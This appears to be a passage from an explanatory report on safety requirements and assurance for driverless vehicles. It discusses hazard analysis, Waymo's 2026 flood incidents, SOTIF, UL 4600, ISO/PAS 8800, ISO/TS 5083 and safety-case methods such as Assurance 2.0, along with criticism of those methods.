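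| Detect obstacles in the van's path | Depot | QM | A | C |
| Keep an emergency stop available | Depot | QM | A | C |

One recommended approach is to start with slow vans in restricted areas and move to harder situations later. This is a sensible use of a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), because a company can start with modest requirements while it gathers experience.

Some of the ratings are questionable. Pandey and colleagues give the van's obstacle detection and braking only ASIL B in the hardest situation because the van's emergency brake makes the hazard more controllable. But the emergency brake consists of that same obstacle detection and braking, so these functions get a lower rating on the assumption that they work. The low ratings in the restricted areas also depend largely on keeping people out, for example with a fence or a locked gate, but none of the six goals requires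 this.

One requirement contains an arithmetic error. The van must stop if the radio link fails for more than three seconds, supposedly because at 15 mph it travels 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. It actually travels about 20 metres. To stop within 10 metres while braking at 3 m/s², it would have to start braking within 0.4 seconds. The mistake is serious but easy to find, because the requirement depends only on a speed, a distance and a time. No similar calculation would reveal a gap in the requirements for driving in a whole city.

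The study has no test results, and the team still has to design the safeguards and try them on hardware. The vans also have an advantage over a robotaxi because the operator decides who may enter the depot and checks every vehicle that joins the system.

### The car that detected the flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal (2026) reported that floodwater swept the car into a creek.

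The car detected that the water might be dangerous but did not respond correctly. An invariant such as "do not enter water that may be too deep" could have stopped it even if the driving software's plan was to continue. But Waymo would then have had to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be before the car stops. If a car meets 1,000 harmless puddles for every dangerous flood and wrongly classifies 1 per cent of those puddles as dangerous, it would stop for ten harmless puddles for every flood it meets.

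Waymo's first remedy was to keep the cars away from the hazard. On the day of the accident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which the cars might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It applied these restrictions to all 3,791 affected cars at once and began developing a permanent remedy. NHTSA records that Waymo did the same after the construction-zone incidents in May.

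A month later, on 20 May, more than 2 inches (5 centimetres) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street and got stuck. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports Waymo's explanation that the flood came before any official warning and before any of the company's own triggers took effect. The restriction failed because the information came too late, not because anyone had forgotten floods.

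According to Waymo, only that car needed recovery, and "a handful" of others were held up. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), one passenger said her taxi got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. A fallback controller needs a safe place to stop, and in a flood the nearest open space may be the most dangerous.

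The restrictions also greatly reduced service. Waymo stopped for a week in Atlanta, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). It paused in Texas because of forecast storms alone, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). In San Antonio, service opened in late February and resumed in September after a pause, so passengers had it for only about two of the first seven months. By September, Waymo had sped up its weather alerts and improved how the cars detect floodwater and navigate around it, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

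### Noticing that the conditions have changed

To enforce a limit on the operating conditions, a company has to define it in measurable terms. "No floods" isn't enough, because a camera image shows the water's surface but not its depth. The company also has to check each limit using information that doesn't depend on the driving software interpreting the situation correctly, since the limit exists because the software may interpret it poorly.

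The information must arrive early enough for a car to finish its trip or reach dry ground. If that takes ten minutes and a street floods five minutes after the rain starts, measuring the rain is too slow and the company has to rely on forecasts, some of which will be false alarms. If one forecast in five is followed by a flood, the fleet stands idle unnecessarily four times for every flood it avoids.

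Weather data also cover only some causes of flooding. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer that question. Without a storm warning, the car would have to recognise the water itself and then find a safe response.

Stopping may not be that response. On 18 November, several robotaxis caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and Waymo suspended its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of water covering two lanes and blocked one of the only lanes that other drivers could still use. Unlike the car in San Antonio, it stayed out of the flood, but an ambulance behind it could have been stuck too.

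St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that Waymo agreed to suspend the service before the next storm. A parked fleet doesn't need to recognise floodwater or choose where to stop, but it also doesn't carry any passengers.

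## What do newer standards put in place of the sequence?

Newer standards keep most of the old steps, but a finished list of requirements is no longer enough. Engineers must also look for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, keep revising the requirements after release, and write an argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The standards mostly let the company decide what counts as safe enough.

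Four documents matter most for road vehicles. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality and is usually called SOTIF. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that no human supervises, requires a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers parts that use artificial intelligence (AI), and ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers a whole ADS. Engineers can also use SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a method rather than a standard.

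| Old step | What stays | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Write the functional requirements | Engineers describe the function first | SOTIF treats gaps in the description as a source of harm |
| Assess the risk and mark requirements | Engineers still consider severity and controllability | SOTIF assigns no integrity level; ISO/TS 5083 has engineers define acceptable risk before they write safety requirements |
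| Allocate requirements | Each part gets its own requirements | ISO/PAS 8800 lets engineers revise them if an AI part can't meet them; SACE has engineers justify every translation |
| Design the subsystems | The V-model | ISO/PAS 8800 adds data management and training |
| Find interactions and repair them | Engineers repeat the earlier steps | SOTIF adds a search for unknown scenarios; UL 4600 adds measurements from the fleet |

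### Hazards without a fault

SOTIF covers two kinds of functional insufficiency: incomplete requirements and limits in the technology, such as a sensor with too short a range (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). An insufficiency causes dangerous behaviour only in certain circumstances, known in the standard as triggering conditions.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lorry with plates of ice on its roof. The automated car behind can't detect the ice well, so it doesn't leave a larger gap. If a plate falls, the car may swerve into the next lane because its engineers specified a poor evasive manoeuvre. Nothing has broken in either case, so the old hazard analysis would have missed both problems.

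The risk assessment is simpler than in ISO 26262. The team asks only whether anyone could get hurt and whether people could generally control the situation. If someone could get hurt and people couldn't generally control it, the team must define how much risk is acceptable and search for the causes. In the earlier parking-brake example, unwanted braking in a car park (S1, E4, C1) received no ASIL. If the car braked because its software misread a shadow, SOTIF would still require the team to address it, because neither severity nor controllability is zero.

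Putze and colleagues call this a step backwards from ASILs, because it ignores exposure and gives no reason for doing so. They also found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard and functional insufficiency depend on it. The simple test makes sense as a filter because it misses few dangerous cases, but it doesn't help a team decide which of 200 remaining hazards needs the most work.

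### Four areas of scenarios

SOTIF sorts every scenario the car might meet into one of four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the team | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the team | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios). For a known hazardous scenario, the team improves the car or restricts where it may drive, then tests it again. To find unknown ones, the team drives on public roads, explores variations in simulation and monitors the fleet over a long period. Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1.

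Scenarios can also move the other way. Before August 2025, a Waymo car waiting behind a school bus was in a known, harmless scenario. Waymo's update made some of these encounters hazardous without anyone knowing, which moved them to area 3, where they stayed until cars began to pass buses. A company that changes its software every few weeks can therefore add scenarios to area 3 while it is working to remove others.

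*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents how many scenarios it contains, not how much risk they pose. Suppose 99 hazardous scenarios each arise once in 10 million hours and one arises once in 10,000 hours. Fixing the 99 rare ones removes 99 per cent of the hazardous scenarios but only 9 per cent of the hazardous encounters.

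### When may the team stop looking?

In the cycle that *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes, the team modifies the car and goes back to the start if the remaining risk fails the acceptance criterion at any stage. If the risk meets the criterion at every stage, the company can release the car, and problems that appear on the road start the cycle again.

The decision to stop therefore depends on the acceptance criterion. A company might require the car to do at least as well as comparable systems, to prevent more harm than it causes, or to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It then turns the criterion into a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a dangerous event. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the formula from the standard's appendix:

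τ = −ln(α) / A

Here τ is the distance, A is the highest acceptable rate of dangerous events, and α is the largest chance the team will accept of passing a car that is too dangerous. If α is 5 per cent, −ln(α) is about 3, which gives the 3/r rule from the section on driverless fleets.

Suppose a company allows unnecessary emergency braking to injure one person per 100 million kilometres. Testing that directly would take 300 million kilometres. But most unnecessary braking hurts nobody, so the standard's appendix lets the team work back to an acceptable rate of braking:

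rate of injuries = rate of braking × P(another car is close behind) × P(its driver can't avoid a collision) × P(the collision injures someone)

If these probabilities are 10, 10 and 50 per cent, one unnecessary braking in 200 causes an injury. The car may then brake unnecessarily once every 500,000 kilometres, and the test shrinks to 1.5 million kilometres. (All these figures are invented.)

Putze and colleagues object that this calculation leaves out other behaviour that causes the same injuries. If ten kinds of dangerous behaviour share the allowance equally, each gets a tenth, and the test distance grows to 15 million kilometres. The probabilities also have the same weakness as exposure ratings, because they depend on how the ADS drives.

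If the car brakes unnecessarily just before the end of the test, it has failed. The team can't then drive further in the hope of a better average. Under the 3/r rule, a car exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the team extends the test to 4.7/r for every car with one failure, that chance rises to about 7.6 per cent.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving, including simulation and combining test results with earlier knowledge. They found important gaps or other shortcomings in all ten and concluded that none could fully replace road tests. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 that suggested about as much test driving for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems, although the formula would require far more for Level 3 than anyone could drive.

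According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), SOTIF sets no limit on the number or probability of hazardous scenarios and suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Putze and colleagues add that none of the main clauses on risk and validation requires companies to quantify risk. Two companies could therefore accept very different levels of remaining risk and both conform to the standard.

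### Rewriting requirements at each level

In the traditional process, engineers link each detailed requirement to the one above it. SACE also requires them to explain why the detailed requirements are enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, describe its eight stages:

1. Define the conditions in which the system will operate.
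2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Define how the system will operate safely, including its top-level safety requirements.
4. Write safety requirements for each level of the design.
5. Develop a design that meets them.
6. Find and control hazardous failures.
7. Keep the system safe when it leaves its intended conditions.
8. Verify the result.

Stages 4 and 5 repeat at every level. Suppose the car may hit at most one in 100,000 of the pedestrians who step in front of it. At the next level, the team might require the perception system to detect a pedestrian early enough to stop in all but one in 200,000 encounters, leaving the other half of the allowance for errors in planning and braking. The team then has to choose a limit on missed images for the neural network and show that meeting it keeps missed encounters within their limit. As the calculations with 21 camera images showed, that reasoning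 fails if the misses happen together. The team wouldn't discover this just by recording a link between the two requirements, but might if it seriously tried to justify that link.

Stage 7 addresses a decision that the old process could leave to a pilot or driver, which is whether the weather is too bad to continue. A driverless car has to detect such conditions itself, as the floods in San Antonio and Atlanta showed. Koopman and Widen argue that the definition of "safe" for such a car has to include enforcing limits on the conditions it drives in.

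SACE relies on AMLAS, the York method covered earlier, for machine-learned parts. But Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge that neither method gives detailed guidance on writing clear requirements for such parts or judging whether those requirements are good enough. Hawkins helped develop both methods, which makes the admission credible. The problem extends to data labelling. In one experiment Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time.

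ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers more sources for these requirements. They start from the safety requirements allocated to the AI system and also use, among other things, a definition of the system's possible inputs and the insufficiencies found in operation, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains.

It also allows for AI systems that fail to meet their requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) notes that engineers may then have to adjust the requirements, during development or after release. Suppose a pedestrian detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 10,000, but the best network misses one in 1,000. The team could relax the detector's requirement and compensate with radar or a lower speed. Relaxing the requirement without any such change would mean accepting a more dangerous car.

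According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its parts. They say the existing standards don't explain how to do this for a Level 3 car, which is why they wrote their own framework.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), extends allocation beyond the car. It covers requirements that the ADS can't fulfil alone, such as those for user training, instructions for ambulance and fire crews, and the organisation of a robotaxi service. The remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals would fall under these requirements.

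### An argument that the fleet can contradict

A safety case starts from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. ISO 26262 already requires a safety case, but only for malfunctions. UL 4600 centres on the safety case, which must cover the whole vehicle and consider damage to property and the environment. Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, and Widen note that it strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, whereas ISO 26262 allows a company to treat each hazard separately and never calculate the total.

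UL 4600 contains a list of pitfalls and long lists of topics that the safety case should address, labeled from "mandatory" to "recommended". It doesn't tell engineers which technology to use, and UL says it sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. The standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", according to the text on GlobalSpec.

The standard's main addition to the repair cycle is the safety performance indicator. This is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the company has to respond. For the school-bus hazard, a company might choose these:

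| Claim | Threshold | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The car waits for stopped school buses | Fewer than 1 illegal pass in 1,000 encounters | Harm or violations that have already happened |
| The car recognises the bus early | Hard braking in fewer than 1 in 200 encounters | Trouble before a car passes a bus |
| Remote assistants identify buses correctly | Fewer than 1 wrong answer in 500 test questions | Trouble before a car passes a bus |

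Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that UL 4600 requires a company to have indicators that give early warning, not only indicators of past harm. In the example, regular test questions might have exposed the confusion about bus signals before the incident in Austin on 12 January 2026.

Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, also looked for ways the indicators could fail. A claim can be false while all its indicators look fine, because nobody measured the right thing. A warning may come too late, or the company may misunderstand its cause. They propose a second layer of indicators that check the others. One would count accidents that happened without an earlier warning. If that number rises, the company knows it is measuring the wrong things, although people may have been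 hurt by then.

### Writing down the reasons for doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to make safety cases more rigorous. Engineers use five kinds of reasoning step: they can make a claim more precise, replace it with an equivalent one, divide it, calculate it, or support it with evidence. A side claim explains why each step is valid. They also record "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish defeaters that contradict a claim from those that only weaken the support for it. An illustrative case for the school buses might contain:

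| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car waits for stopped school buses |
| More precise claim | It illegally passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Evidence | 3,000 encounters without a violation |
| Side claim | These encounters resemble the ones the car will meet |
| Defeater that weakens the support | The company has since changed how the software predicts other road users |
| Defeater that contradicts the claim | A school-bus camera recorded repeated violations |

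The team has to answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. They held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in the group's own templates.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, applied Assurance 2.0 to the driving system of the British company Wayve, which employs one of them. Because Wayve uses a single neural network for the whole driving task, they couldn't divide the argument into parts for perception and planning, so they divided it by the work people do. They split development into requirements, testing and operation, and split these into 15 stages. For each stage, the case must cover the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and must show that someone has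 checked each of the five. This makes 10 smaller cases per stage, or 150 in total before anyone adds a defeater, so they created spreadsheets to manage them.

The published examples cover the documents used for requirements, the people who do the testing, and the methods used after release. The evidence about the testers consists of their CVs and a check of their qualifications. Good testers matter, but their qualifications are not evidence that the car behaves safely, for example by stopping for a child.

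The argument has a bigger weakness at the top. Chen and colleagues replace "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements" and add a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct, which engineers find very hard to establish for a driverless car. Assurance 2.0 usefully makes this assumption visible, but the 150 well-documented cases beneath it can't show that it is true.

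### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation's counterpart to ISO/PAS 8800 is ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for machine learning that SAE International and its European partner EUROCAE have been developing together. It concentrates on models that developers train and freeze beforehand, so an aircraft wouldn't learn during flight.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has described a similar process as W-shaped instead of V-shaped. Engineers write requirements for the data and the model, train the model and verify it. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because compressing a model to fit a smaller processor can change its outputs. The rest of the aircraft keeps its usual design assurance levels.

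### Where the rules stand in December 2026

ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 are still being revised. The ballot on the draft of ISO 26262 Part 8 runs until early January 2027.

The newer documents are changing too. The third edition of UL 4600, published in March 2023, extended the standard to lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). ISO published ISO/TS 5083 in April 2025 and began a project to revise it on 1 December 2025. The current edition exempts every ADS that was in operation or under development before publication, including the robotaxis then on the road.

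The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, already has some legal force. Putze and colleagues report that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. In Germany, following the standard is enough to show that a safety assessment meets the state of the art. The UN has also been preparing a broader regulation for ADSs, with a target adoption date of June 2026. In the United States, according to UL Standards & Engagement, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require manufacturers of automated lorries to present a safety case showing that their lorries are at least as safe as conventional ones. UL Standards & Engagement publishes UL 4600 and would benefit from such a law.

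### Is an argument better than a checklist?

Supporters say that an argument suits a system whose requirements nobody can complete in advance. A completed checklist shows that engineers did what its writers thought of, but a safety case requires them to explain why that was enough for this particular car. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, add that the case for an autonomous system must be a living document. Their tool, which they demonstrated on an underwater vehicle, links the case to designs and test results so that engineers can see which parts of the argument to review when the design changes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends starting the argument while engineers are still writing requirements, when gaps in it can still influence the design.

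The most serious objection concerns confirmation bias. Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the Nimrod had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the safety case had missed serious dangers.

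Defeaters are a sensible answer to this, but Chen and colleagues say that Assurance 2.0 still has problems with confirmation bias and with handling defeaters in practice. An engineer under pressure to release a car can write down ten weak objections and refute them all. The method will probably work better if the people looking for defeaters don't answer to the manager who wants the release. Chen and colleagues also note that companies sometimes write the case to document decisions they have already made, when it can no longer improve the design.

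Although nobody can count unknown scenarios, a team can estimate how often it will meet a new one. Suppose test cars drive 10,000 hours and encounter 50 kinds of unexpected scenario exactly once each. A standard statistical estimate, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, puts the rate of entirely new kinds at about 50 per 10,000 hours, or one every 200 hours. A team can learn from this estimate that it is far from finished. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the next new scenario will be, and it no longer holds if the company changes the software or starts driving in another city.

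Critics also say that conformity shows only that a company followed a process, not that its system is safe. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that assurance still relies heavily on process, and considers the problem of demonstrating an autonomous system's safety unsolved. UL 4600 is open to this criticism because the company that writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means, so it could satisfy the standard with excellent evidence for a weak definition. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents the two documents as complementary, and ISO/TS 5083 requires a company to define its risk acceptance criteria. But somebody outside the company still has to judge whether those criteria are strict enough.

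The case for the newer methods rests on reasoning and worked examples. Ratiu and colleagues analysed an argument, Wei and colleagues demonstrated a tool, and Chen and colleagues filled in part of a template. None of them compared injuries, or even dangerous mistakes, in vehicles developed with and without the method. Waymo's low crash rate can't substitute for that comparison, because it reflects the company's sensors, software, choice of roads and remote assistants as well as the way its engineers write requirements.
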